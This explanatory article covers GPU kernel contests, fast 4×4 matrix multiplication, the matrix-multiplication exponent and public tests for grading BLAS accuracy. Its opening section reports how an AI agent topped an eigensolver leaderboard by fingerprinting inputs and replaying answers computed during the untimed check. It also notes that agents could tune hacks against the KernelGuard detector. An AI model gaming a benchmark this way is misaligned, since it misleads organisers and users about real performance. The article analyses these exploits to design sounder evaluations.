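Here diag(L) is the matrix with the eigenvalues on its diagonal. The score was the geometric mean of the times for thirteen workloads, which ranged from twenty matrices with 32 rows to eight matrices with 2,048 rows.

In July 2026 an entry topped the leaderboard at 1.203 milliseconds, 5.9 times as fast as the runner-up. The AI agent that built it for its user later explained the result in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, under the name Twinkle. The agent's best valid solver took 29.932 milliseconds.

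That valid solver called Nvidia's batched routine and added faster methods for matrices with a special structure. In one workload, nearly all the eigenvalues are very close to 1 or −1. For such a matrix, (I − A)/2 projects almost exactly onto the directions with eigenvalues near −1, so the solver can get them directly from that matrix without a search. The solver took 8.4 milliseconds on this workload, compared with 107 milliseconds for the same number of ordinary matrices of the same size. Because the score is a geometric mean, a 13-fold speedup on one of the thirteen workloads lowers it by about 18%, which gives entrants a strong reason to write code for particular test matrices.

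The method can also return the centre of each cluster instead of the individual eigenvalues, because the resulting error is within the checker's tolerance. A user who needed the differences within a cluster would not get them.

The 1.203-millisecond entry worked in another way. Before starting the timer, the evaluator generated the inputs, passed copies of them to the kernel and checked the answers. It then passed matrices with the same contents to the same running program and timed the calls. The agent's code took advantage of this in three steps:

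1. On each call, it read 256 evenly spaced numbers from the input and combined them with the input's dimensions into a fingerprint.
2. If the fingerprint was new, it calculated the eigenvalues and eigenvectors and stored them in GPU memory.
3. If it had seen the fingerprint before, it returned the stored answer.

The code therefore did all the actual computation during the untimed check. The 1.203 milliseconds mostly covered reading the 256 numbers and looking up the fingerprint. The eigenvectors for the central workload, 640 matrices with 512 rows, fill 640 megabytes, which is within the limit of about 900 megabytes set in the code.

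The kernel passed every accuracy check because its answers were correct. In Sakana's case, running the kernel before the reference revealed that it had taken its answer from the reference. The same test would not have caught this kernel, which had calculated the answer itself. The evaluator also cleared the GPU's on-chip cache before each timed run, but the answers were in the main GPU memory, which this does not clear.

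A comparison with the hardware limit might not have exposed it either. Reading the 640 matrices and writing their eigenvectors moves about 1.3 billion bytes. A B200 can move roughly 8 trillion bytes per second, so the minimum time set by memory bandwidth is below 0.2 milliseconds. The gap between this entry and all the others was a better warning sign.

The fingerprint also made the kernel unsafe. The central workload contains about 168 million numbers, and the code read only 256 of them. Two inputs that agreed in those positions and differed elsewhere would get the same answer, which would be wrong for the second one.

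Storing answers is a legitimate optimization if a service's customers often submit the same matrix, and 1.203 milliseconds would then be a fair figure for a repeated request. But the contest was about calculating the answer, so Twinkle treated the score as an exploit, and the entry has since disappeared from the ranking. The user's remaining entry ranked 27th at 39.976 milliseconds. The faster figure, 29.932 milliseconds, comes from the agent's own runs on the contest's benchmark system and never appeared as an accepted public score.

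### Fresh inputs for every timed call

The remedy is to time each call on a new input. The evaluator generates a matrix from a new random seed, starts the timer, calls the kernel, stops the timer and then checks the answer, so the measured time includes only the kernel's work.

Keeping the seed secret is not enough to prevent the reuse of stored answers. If the evaluator timed the same secret matrix ten times, the first call would store the answer and the other nine would reuse it. Copying the input is also not enough, because a fingerprint depends on the input's contents, not their location in memory. *SOL-ExecBench*, which lists stored state as one of three main families of exploits, copies inputs between runs and clears the cache. The eigenvalue contest did both, except that it passed the original in the timed call, and the exploit still worked. SOL-ExecBench also randomizes the inputs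 of its correctness trials, but the inputs of the timed runs matter most for preventing the reuse of stored answers.

Fresh inputs make timing a little noisier because some matrices take longer than others, so an evaluator may need more runs. Giving every candidate the same sequence of new matrices can reduce the noise. Starting a new process for each measurement gives further protection by clearing anything the kernel kept in its own memory, but it takes longer.

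Some less demanding checks can identify suspicious entries. An evaluator can look for a first call that is much slower than the rest, although compiling a kernel on first use has the same effect. It can also monitor how much GPU memory the program keeps, or test more distinct inputs than that memory could store answers for. Changing a few numbers in a matrix that the kernel has already processed would expose a fingerprint that samples only some positions, provided that the changes are made elsewhere in the matrix.

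### KernelGuard

GPU MODE also screens the code itself. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* reports results from three contests on AMD hardware with 182,798 submissions over 32 days. The evaluation code was public, and entrants found exploits ranging from manipulating the timer to producing physically impossible scores. Hacks fell from 3.45% of submissions (4,889 of 141,800) before the organizers introduced KernelGuard to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards.

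Experts wrote KernelGuard's first rules. When its language model finds a new exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes another fixed rule. Detecting later copies of the exploit then takes almost no resources, and people can read the rule to see why the system flagged an entry.

The drop is large, but it is less certain that the screening caused it. The two rates come from earlier and later parts of the contests, not from similar entrants with and without the screening. They also count submissions, and a single agent in a loop can make hundreds, so the rate could change considerably if a few entrants gave up one trick. Neither figure includes hacks that nobody recognized.

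The public software package, *KernelGuard*, contains the rule-based detector. It can run as a web service that a contest platform calls for each submission, and its strict setting flags more code for review than its default. AI agents can also connect to it directly, which helps an honest entrant find a problem before submitting, but an agent could use the same connection to revise a hack until the detector no longer flags it.

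Measurements can be unreliable even without a hack, and screening code can't fix that. *KernelBot Competition Data*, GPU MODE's archive of submissions, warns in its notes that the timings for one set of B200 problems are brittle. In another contest, measurements became unreliable midway, and the organizers opened a second leaderboard on different machines.

Stored answers are also hard to catch with rules about source code. The agent's valid eigenvalue solver kept data between calls too, reusing its connection to Nvidia's library and its working memory, which is good practice. A rule against keeping any data would reject that solver, while enforcing a narrower rule would require detecting a saved answer in a Python variable, a file, shared memory or a compiled extension. If every timed call uses a new matrix, the evaluator doesn't need to find the saved answer, because that answer is for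 a different matrix.

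## Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications: proved correct, then tested for accuracy

The checker in the QR contest could test only one factorization at a time, so an entry that passed could still fail on the next matrix. A fast method for multiplying small matrices is a fixed formula, which a computer can prove correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve's formula for 4×4 matrices, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Mathematicians outside the company have since studied the formula's speed and rounding errors, which the proof doesn't cover.

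### From 8 multiplications to 7

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, two for each entry of the result. Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. For matrices with entries a and b, it forms seven products and combines them into the entries c:

| Products | Entries of the result |
|---|---|
| m₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₁₁ = m₅ + m₄ − m₂ + m₆ |
| m₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | c₁₂ = m₁ + m₂ |
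| m₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₂₁ = m₃ + m₆ |
| m₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | c₂₂ = m₅ + m₇ + m₁ − m₃ |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | |
| m₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | |
| m₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |

The method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary one needs 4, so it isn't worthwhile for single numbers. But every product in the formula keeps the a entries to the left of the b entries, so the method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. Multiplying large blocks takes far longer than adding them, so avoiding one multiplication saves more time than the extra additions and subtractions take.

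A 4×4 matrix can be divided into a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Applying the formula to the blocks, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices uses the formula at ten levels and takes 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications, compared with 1.07 billion for the ordinary method. In general, multiplying two n×n matrices this way takes n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.8074, multiplications.

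Applied recursively, a 4×4 formula with 48 products lowers the exponent to log₄ 48, or about 2.7925. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices then takes 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications, about 10% fewer than Strassen's algorithm.

AlphaEvolve proposed search programs, one of which found this formula. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it started from a minimal code skeleton and made 15 successive changes to turn it into a program that searches for formulas by gradient-based optimization. Anyone can check the formula without trusting the program that found it. According to Google DeepMind's white paper, the same work improved the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes.

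### The 4,096 equations

Every method of this kind has the same structure, which Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* writes as a sum of r products. For r = 48:

AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + L₂(A)R₂(B)P₂ + … + L₄₈(A)R₄₈(B)P₄₈

Here Lₛ(A) is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of A, Rₛ(B) is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of B, and Pₛ contains the weight of their product in each of the 16 entries of the result. Three 48 × 16 tables of coefficients therefore describe the whole algorithm.

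Multiplying out the brackets turns each entry of the result into a sum of terms, each a number times one entry of A times one entry of B. The algorithm is correct if all these numbers match the ordinary formula. There is one condition for every choice of an entry i of A, an entry j of B and an entry k of the result:

L₁ᵢR₁ⱼP₁ₖ + L₂ᵢR₂ⱼP₂ₖ + … = 1 or 0

The right-hand side is 1 for the 64 combinations that occur in the ordinary 4×4 formula and 0 for all others. In Strassen's method, for example, a₁₁b₂₂ should not appear in c₁₂, and it cancels because m₁ contributes −1 and m₂ contributes +1. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes the target values for 2×2 matrices as a 4×4×4 table, which gives 64 equations. For 4×4 matrices, the table is 16×16×16 and gives 4,096 equations.

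A computer can check all 4,096 equations in a fraction of a second. Outside programmers also multiplied out the published formula with algebra software and recovered the ordinary matrix product.

The check has to use exact arithmetic. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) describes an older family of formulas whose error vanishes only as a parameter shrinks towards zero. A numerical search can therefore get ever closer to satisfying the equations without approaching an exact solution. The coefficients of the 48-product formula are simple fractions, so a computer can check the formula without rounding.

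The equations show that 48 products are enough, but they don't rule out a formula with fewer. Epoch AI lists finding such a formula as an open problem and considers 48 unlikely to be the minimum.

### Was it the first improvement in 56 years?

Google DeepMind's white paper called the result "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". The qualifier "in this setting" matters because methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. The online post *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* found the paper mostly careful on this point but criticized a sentence in its introduction as confusing.

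Shmuel Winograd published one such method in 1968. It rewrites part of a matrix entry as:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The last two terms each depend on only one of the matrices, so the method can reuse them across a row or column. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications, the same number as AlphaEvolve's formula. But the identity assumes that y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂, which holds for numbers but generally not for matrices. The method therefore fails when the entries are blocks, so it cannot lower the exponent. A footnote in the white paper, quoted in the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found*, makes the same distinction.

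DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had also found a formula with 47 products. That formula works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, because its coefficients satisfy the equations only up to multiples of 2.

In November 2024, Igor Kaporin announced a complex-valued result closer to AlphaEvolve's, so AlphaEvolve's claim to be first is open to dispute. However, AlphaEvolve's formula turned out to be more useful. Yoav Moran, Oded Schwartz and Shuncheng Yuan compared the two formulas in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) and concluded that no change of coordinates removes the complex numbers from Kaporin's.

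Complex coefficients are a practical drawback for users with real matrices. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so the 48 products could cost as many as 144, far more than the ordinary 64. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's formula. Their method starts from an identity that holds for any invertible matrices U, V and W:

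AB = U · (U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) · W⁻¹

Applying the formula to the two matrices in brackets still takes 48 products. Multiplying by U, V and W only forms weighted sums with fixed weights, so these steps can be included in the three coefficient tables. Each choice of U, V and W gives another correct formula with 48 products.

Dumas and colleagues used the formula's symmetries to find a choice that removes every complex coefficient. The 48 products form one group of 16 and one of 32, and the symmetries generate each group from a single product, so they only had to make two products and four symmetries free of complex numbers. The resulting version works in any number system that allows division by 2, and the paper includes a program for checking it. Moran and colleagues confirmed the result independently.

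### How rounding errors grow

The equations guarantee the right answer only in exact arithmetic. Suppose a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 100,000,000. The entry c₁₂ should be 1 × 1 + 0 × 100,000,000 = 1, and the ordinary method returns 1. Strassen's method calculates m₁ = 1 − 100,000,000, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to −100,000,000. It then adds m₂ = 100,000,000 and returns 0.

The entry is completely wrong, but the error of 1 is tiny compared with the largest number in the input. Error bounds for fast methods therefore use the size of the whole matrices. The simplest measure of that size is the max norm, the largest absolute value of any entry.

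*Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) identifies the growth factor γ as the main influence on the bound. For the max norm, γ is the largest total for any entry of the result. Each product that contributes to an entry adds to that entry's total the sum of the absolute values of the product's weights on A, multiplied by the same sum for B and by the absolute value of the product's own weight in the entry.

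For c₁₁ in Strassen's method, m₅ and m₄ each contribute 2 × 2 = 4, and m₂ and m₆ each contribute 2, for a total of 12. No other entry has a larger total. The same calculation for the ordinary method gives 2.

Each level of recursion multiplies the error bound by about γ. A formula for k×k matrices needs log_k n levels to reach single numbers, so the bound is roughly:

largest error ≤ constant × n^(log_k γ) × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖ × u

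Here ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the norms of the two matrices, and u is the unit roundoff. A 4×4 formula needs half as many levels of recursion as a 2×2 formula, so its growth factor should be compared with the square of Strassen's, 12² = 144.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, used the freedom to choose U, V and W again, this time to reduce the growth factor. They compared the result with their first version and three 2×2 methods:

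| Method | Max-norm growth factor | Max-norm exponent | Mixed-norm growth factor | Mixed-norm exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd's variant, 2×2 | 18 | 4.170 | 8 | 3 |
| Strassen, 2×2 | 12 | 3.585 | 6.829 | 2.772 |
| More accurate variant, 2×2 | 17.48 | 4.128 | 5.966 | 2.577 |
| First rational version, 4×4 | 288 | 4.085 | 38.163 | 2.628 |
| Improved version, 4×4 | 148 | 3.605 | 25.456 | 2.335 |

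In the max norm, the improved version is nearly as good as Strassen's method, at 148 compared with 144. For matrices with 1,024 rows, its error bound is about 15% larger than Strassen's, ignoring constants. The first rational version's bound is about 28 times the improved version's, although both are correct and use the same number of multiplications.

The mixed norm still measures the largest error in the result, but it measures each input by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The improved version has the lowest exponent of the five methods in this norm, but its mixed-norm bound can be larger than the max-norm bound. If all entries are about 1, each input has a mixed-norm size of about n, so the mixed-norm bound grows as n^2.335 × n × n = n^4.335, while the max-norm bound grows as n^3.605. The mixed-norm bound is smaller for matrices with a few large entries and many small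 ones.

Since the two bounds rank the methods differently, Dumas and colleagues also measured actual errors. They multiplied random matrices with normally distributed entries and recorded the largest error at different sizes. The ranking matched that of the mixed-norm exponents, and the improved version was the most accurate at almost every size. Strassen's method was less accurate than even the first rational version, despite its better max-norm bound.

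These experiments are good evidence for matrices whose entries have similar sizes. They don't cover inputs like the one above, where one entry is 100 million times another. They also compare fast methods only with one another, and Dumas and colleagues note that such methods produce larger errors than the ordinary method.

### When the new method needs fewer operations

The exponent gives the number of operations only up to a constant, which depends on the additions. If a k×k formula with r products needs q additions and other simple operations, recursion down to single numbers takes about:

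(1 + q / (r − k²)) × n^(log_k r) operations

Winograd's variant of Strassen's method reduces the 18 additions to 15, so its constant is 1 + 15/(7 − 4) = 6. The first rational 48-product version needs 315 such operations, which gives 1 + 315/(48 − 16), or about 10.84. A later version needs 230, which gives 8.1875. The new method has the smaller exponent but the larger constant, so it uses fewer operations only if n is large enough. For the later version, the two counts are equal when:

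8.1875 × n^2.7925 = 6 × n^2.8074

Solving this with unrounded exponents gives n ≈ 1.2 billion. A matrix of that size, stored as 64-bit numbers, would take up about 11 million terabytes.

The exponents differ by only 0.015, so small changes to the constants move this crossover enormously. In October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced the number of simple operations to 204 and the constant to 7.375. They also give improved constants for both methods when a program stores the matrices in a different basis, which means converting them at the start and the result at the end. Comparing the leading terms gives these crossovers:

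| 48-product version | Its constant | Constant of Winograd's variant | Crossover n |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rational | 10.84 | 6 | 2 × 10^17 |
| Most accurate | 9.875 | 6 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Fewest nonzero coefficients | 8.1875 | 6 | 1.2 billion |
| October 2026 | 7.375 | 6 | 1.06 million |
| October 2026 | 7.375 | 5.73, two levels combined | 24 million |
| October 2026, different basis | 5.67 | 5, different basis | 4,500 |

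The last figure leaves out the work of converting the matrices, which matters at such sizes and would raise the crossover. The most accurate version does not use the fewest operations, so a user cannot combine the accuracy results for one version with the operation count for another.

All these figures assume that both methods continue down to single numbers, where the many additions are most wasteful. A practical program would stop earlier and multiply the remaining blocks in the ordinary way. Suppose one step of the October formula and two steps of Winograd's variant both end with m×m blocks. The new formula saves one block product, or 2m³ − m² operations, but needs 204 other block operations, compared with 60 + 105 = 165 for Winograd's. It therefore uses fewer operations once m exceeds 20 (n above 80), though this one step never saves more than about 2%.

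A lower operation count still doesn't guarantee a shorter running time, because additions need a lot of memory traffic. On an H100 with 16-bit numbers, suppose each of the 39 extra block operations reads two blocks from main memory and writes one. At the peak rates used earlier, doing one fewer block multiplication would save more time than this traffic takes only when n exceeds about 140,000. The three matrices would then need about 115 gigabytes, more than the H100's 80. Combining several additions in one pass would reduce the traffic, so this is only a rough estimate.

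Dumas and colleagues count operations but do not report running times. Their earlier paper lists memory use and cache efficiency among the remaining practical problems. The programmer of one early implementation of AlphaEvolve's original formula reported that it was slower than Strassen's method.

### The exponent is 9/4

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest exponent that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the product of two n×n matrices has n² entries to compute. The 48-multiplication formula shows only that ω is at most 2.7925, and more complicated constructions had already lowered the bound to about 2.37.

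*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimization program that produces a bound on ω in about five hours on one GPU. According to Pass, the record fell from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Floating-point errors could produce a gain that small, so a separate program rounded the solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. It replaced each logarithm with a fraction chosen to keep the bound valid.

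The record stood only until October 2026, when OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. On 24 November it published a proof that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

Outside mathematicians quickly found their own proofs of the upper bound. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extends it to every field, meaning every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) proves the same extension more simply. Amanov and colleagues also showed that the ingredients of OpenAI's construction cannot give an exponent below 9/4. That limit applies only to this type of construction,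 so the lower bound for all algorithms needed a separate proof.

OpenAI's first proof showed that suitable algorithms exist without constructing them. Pass constructs one, starting from a way to save polynomial multiplications. Suppose a program needs the products of one polynomial A with c + 1 others, P₁ to P_(c+1). Instead of multiplying A by each of them, it multiplies A by the c differences Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, where z is the variable. If it multiplies the j-th result by z^(j−1) and adds them all up, the middle terms cancel:

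AP₁ − z^c · AP_(c+1)

If c is large enough, the two remaining products occupy separate powers of z, so the program can read off AP₁ and recover the others one after another. Pass, following OpenAI, uses the gap of unused powers between the two to obtain part of another product. This gives c + 2 results from c multiplications, a gain of a factor of 1 + 2/c, but the polynomials become about 1 + 3/c times as long.

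Repeating this in many variables produces a formula that works like Strassen's, but for much larger blocks. Its exponent can be as close as one likes to:

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10, the exponent is about 2.367, which is below the earlier record. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

The lower bound has a proof in Lean, the proof language that AlphaProof used for the Kakeya construction. According to Maier, Lean checked the theorem that the smallest exponent is 9/4 over every field for programs that use only constants, inputs, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each operation counts as one unit, and the output must equal the matrix product as an exact algebraic identity. A tool called Comparator can confirm that a Lean proof establishes exactly the stated theorem from Lean's standard axioms, so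 a reader has to examine only the short statement.

The Lean statement leaves out division, which OpenAI's written theorem allows. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields, programs can avoid division without increasing the exponent. The written theorem also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up, for n×n matrices. The Lean proof doesn't cover this bound. For 4×4 matrices the bound is only 12, so it doesn't rule out a formula with 47 multiplications.

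Neither bound implies anything about running time. The exponent describes how the number of operations increases as n grows without limit, and constant factors don't change it. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Even with a constant of one trillion, it would need fewer operations than Winograd's variant only above about n = 10^20. The theorem also doesn't account for the time needed to move data through memory.

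The exponent also gives no information about rounding error. The two rational 48-product versions have the same exponent, but one has nearly twice the growth factor of the other. Pass's algorithm works with exact integers, so it involves no rounding. A floating-point version would need its own error analysis, because its accuracy would depend on the coefficients and the number of levels.

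## Grading a matrix library whose code cannot be read

Error bounds like those for the 4×4 formulas are useful only to people who know which formula their software uses. Chip makers often keep the code of their matrix libraries secret, so users can't tell whether a library multiplies matrices in the ordinary way, with a method related to Strassen's, or in low-precision arithmetic. In September 2026 Demmel and colleagues proposed public tests for grading such a library from its outputs alone. The tests are for the BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), a standard set of routines for matrix arithmetic, especially its matrix multiplication.

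Demmel and colleagues first wanted the tests to identify the hidden algorithm. They gave this up because the range of possible algorithms kept growing and nobody could predict what a language model might write next. They cite the contest for fast QR factorization as a reason to stop assuming that trustworthy professionals write and test numerical libraries. The tests therefore check which error bound a program satisfies, whatever method it uses.

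### Three error bounds

Suppose a program multiplies two n×n matrices A and B. The grade depends on how large an error it can make in the entry in row i and column j of the product:

| Grade | Largest error allowed in entry (i, j) |
|---|---|
| A | f(n) × u × (\|aᵢ₁\|\|b₁ⱼ\| + … + \|aᵢₙ\|\|bₙⱼ\|) |
| B | f(n) × u × largest entry in row i of A × largest entry in column j of B |
| C | f(n) × u × largest entry of A × largest entry of B |

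"Largest" means largest in absolute value, and u is the unit roundoff, 2^-53 in 64-bit arithmetic. The sum in the first row is an entry of |A||B|, the product of the two matrices after all minus signs are removed from their entries. The factor f(n) can differ between grades but must grow no faster than some power of n. The tests use n for grade A and n² for grade B. A program that satisfies one bound also satisfies the weaker ones below it.

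In the 2×2 example from the last section, Strassen's method in 32-bit arithmetic returned 0 instead of 1 for c₁₂. Grade A allows an error of about 0.0000001 in this entry, while grade B allows about 24 because b₂₂ is 100,000,000. If the other row of matrix A contained an entry of a million, the limit for grade C would become a million times larger, but the limit for grade B would stay the same.

In the ordinary method, b₂₂ affects c₁₂ only after being multiplied by a₁₂, which is zero here, so it adds no error. Strassen's method combines b₂₂ with other entries before multiplying and cancels it afterwards, which leaves a rounding error proportional to b₂₂. Better coefficients can't fix this. As Demmel and colleagues explain, Webb Miller proved in the 1970s that any method satisfying the A bound needs on the order of n³ operations, so no Strassen-like method, including the 48-multiplication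 formula, can earn an A.

### What the grade means for other routines

Fast routines for QR, LU and Cholesky factorization do much of their computation by multiplying blocks of a matrix. LU factorization writes a matrix as a lower triangular matrix times an upper triangular one, which makes a system of linear equations easy to solve. Cholesky factorization does the same for symmetric positive definite matrices but needs only one triangular matrix.

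A grade of C is enough for the usual guarantee of a small backward error, measured against the largest entries of the matrix. *Communication-Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Strassen's Matrix Multiplication* (2012) concludes that using Strassen's method inside a larger calculation often does not harm that calculation's stability. But a C gives less protection when some rows or columns of a matrix have much larger entries than others, as may happen if one unknown is in millimetres and another in kilometres.

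The matrix with rows (10^12, 500,000) and (500,000, 1) has a condition number of about 1.3 × 10^12, so a grade of C guarantees only about four of the sixteen digits in 64-bit arithmetic. Dividing the first row and the first column by a million gives a matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), whose condition number is 3. Ordinary Cholesky factorization has an error bound that depends on this smaller condition number, even without rescaling the matrix. The bound measures the error in the rescaled unknowns.

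Demmel and colleagues prove that one simple blocked version of Cholesky keeps this better bound if the routines it calls get an A or a B, but not if they get a C. They conjecture the same for LU and QR. A B may therefore be as good as an A for these uses. Someone who has only routines graded C can rescale the matrix before a Cholesky factorization, which takes on the order of n² extra operations.

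### Planted zeros

If every term in a sum is zero, the A bound for that entry is zero, so the program must return exactly 0. The simplest test therefore fills two matrices with random numbers, then sets some rows of the first and some columns of the second to zero.

A small example shows why Strassen's method fails. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, and let A have the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1) and B the rows (1.23, 3.21) and (4.56, 7.88). The first row of the product should be zero. Strassen's method calculates its first entry as m₅ + m₄ − m₂ + m₆, where:

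- m₅ = (0 + 1)(1.23 + 7.88) = 9.11
- m₄ = (0 − 1)(4.56 + 7.88) = −12.44, which rounds to −12.4
- m₂ = (0 + 0) × 7.88 = 0
- m₆ = 1 × (4.56 − 1.23) = 3.33

The total is 0.04 instead of 0 because the computer rounded 12.44 to 12.4. The second entry is correct because both of its products, m₁ and m₂, are zero.

*Grading the BLAS* (Vanover, 2025) describes an early trial of this test by one of its developers, in which a simple version of Strassen's method returned only 69% of the 2.4 million expected zeros. Five other implementations returned all of them. The published results include a test on matrices with 32 rows, where half the rows of A and half the columns of B were zero. The product should have contained 768 zeros, but Strassen's method got 524 of them wrong.

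A program can hide this failure by scaling. It divides each row of A and each column of B by its length, multiplies the scaled matrices and then reverses the scaling. This adds little computation and raises Strassen's method from a C to a B. *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication* (2015) found that fast multiplication with scaling can still outperform the ordinary method. A row of zeros has length zero, which the program can't divide by, so it has to handle that row separately and fill in the zeros itself. It then gets all 768 right without deserving an A. A programmer might do this without thinking of the test, and Demmel and colleagues count such unintentional cases as gaming too.

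The next test has no empty rows or columns. It pairs a row such as (3, 0, 5, 0) with a column such as (0, 2, 0, 7), so every product in the sum is zero. These rows and columns have nothing unusual for scaling to correct, and the scaled version of Strassen's method got 14 of 16 planted zeros wrong.

Demmel, Li and colleagues labelled this test "Not Gamable" in their 2024 slides, *How to grade the accuracy of an implementation of the BLAS*. But an audience member at a presentation suggested getting around it by setting every result smaller than the expected rounding error to zero. With this addition, the scaled method got all 16 right.

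Demmel and colleagues responded by adding tiny values to half of the 16 pairs. In each of these pairs, the row and the column now have 2^-500 in the same position, so the correct result is 2^-1000 instead of zero. A 64-bit number can represent 2^-1000, but a program that clears small results will return 0. The other nonzero entries in these rows and columns are about 2^500, so scaling shrinks each tiny entry to about 2^-1000. The product of two such entries is about 2^-2000, which is too small for a 64-bit number.

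The numbers of wrong values in the three tests were:

| Method | Zero rows and columns | Complementary zeros | Tiny planted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 of 768 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Strassen | 524 of 768 | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Strassen, scaled | 0 of 768 | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Strassen, scaled, small results set to zero | 0 of 768 | 0 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Emulated 64-bit arithmetic (two versions) | 0 of 768 | 0 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

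The paper's text gives 14 instead of 15 for the scaled method in the last test, which does not change the grade.

### Numbers of very different sizes

The emulated methods in the last row of the table exist because GPUs built for AI multiply 8-bit integers much faster than 64-bit floating-point numbers. One version of the Ozaki scheme cuts each 64-bit number into 8-bit slices, multiplies the slices and adds up the results. A second version stores remainders after division by several small numbers and reconstructs the product from them. Integers have no exponents, so all the numbers in a row of A, or in a column of B, share one scale, set by the largest.

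Small numbers can then become zero. Suppose the scheme keeps four decimal digits. The row (1000, 1, 0.001) becomes (1000, 1, 0), and the column (0.001, 1, 1000) becomes (0, 1, 1000). Their product should be 3, because each of the three terms is 1, but the scheme returns 1. Demmel and colleagues used this idea to build a test with powers of two between 2^-1000 and 2^1000, and both emulations returned only zeros.

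The test divides each error by u times the matching entry of |A||B|. For matrices with 32 rows, the result must stay below 32 to earn a grade of A. Both emulations scored about 9 × 10^15, but a different kind of scaling hides the problem. Multiplying the third column of A by 1,000 and dividing the third row of B by 1,000 leaves the product unchanged, and similar steps turn the row in the example into (1, 1, 1). With this scaling, the emulations scored 0.03, while Strassen's method still narrowly failed at 35.6.

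To defeat the scaling, the next test shifts each row of A one place further than the row above it and shifts the columns of B in the same way. Every column of A then contains both huge and tiny numbers, which no scaling can even out. The test also shuffles the rows and columns to hide the pattern. A final version changes some signs at random so a program can't recognize the matrices by their all-positive entries. The emulations failed both versions by a factor of at least 10^14, with or without scaling.

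Another test separates grade B from grade C by multiplying the rows of matrix A and the columns of matrix B by very different powers of two. The grade B bound changes in proportion, so a grade B program should be unaffected. Against a limit of 1,024, the two emulations scored 163 and 35, and Strassen's method scored about 10^283. Strassen's method with scaling scored 1,200 and narrowly failed, although in theory it satisfies the grade B bound. This failure depends on the choice of n² as the limit, because the definition of grade B allows any power of n. The growth factor of 12 per level would permit a score of about 12^5, or 249,000, for this size.

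Another test helps confirm the grades by showing what kind of method a program uses. It reorders the columns of A and the rows of B in the same way, which changes only the order of the terms in each sum. The ordinary method's results changed by at most 6 parts in 10^16. The emulations' results didn't change, because they add integers exactly. The results of Strassen's method changed far more.

### Mixed tests and secret seeds

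Since the tests are public, a program could recognize the test matrices, as most of the leading QR entries did, and use a slow, accurate method only for them. Demmel and colleagues think an AI is more likely than a human developer to game the tests this aggressively, and they suggest hiding several tests in one multiplication. The tester randomly picks the matrix dimensions and a selection from four tests: the tiny planted values, the wide range with changed signs, the test for a grade of B, and the reordering. The tester puts each test into its own randomly chosen rows of A and columns of B, then checks the matching block of the product. The published results cover only the separate tests, so they give no evidence of how well the combined test works.

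The test code also lets users choose their own random seeds. The default seeds are public so that anyone can reproduce a result exactly, but Demmel and colleagues also plan to test with secret seeds and advise others to do the same. A secret seed prevents a program from storing the answers for particular matrices. It doesn't hide the general pattern, which anyone can read in the test code, but the shuffling and mixing are meant to ensure that finding the pattern in a given matrix takes a lot of computation.

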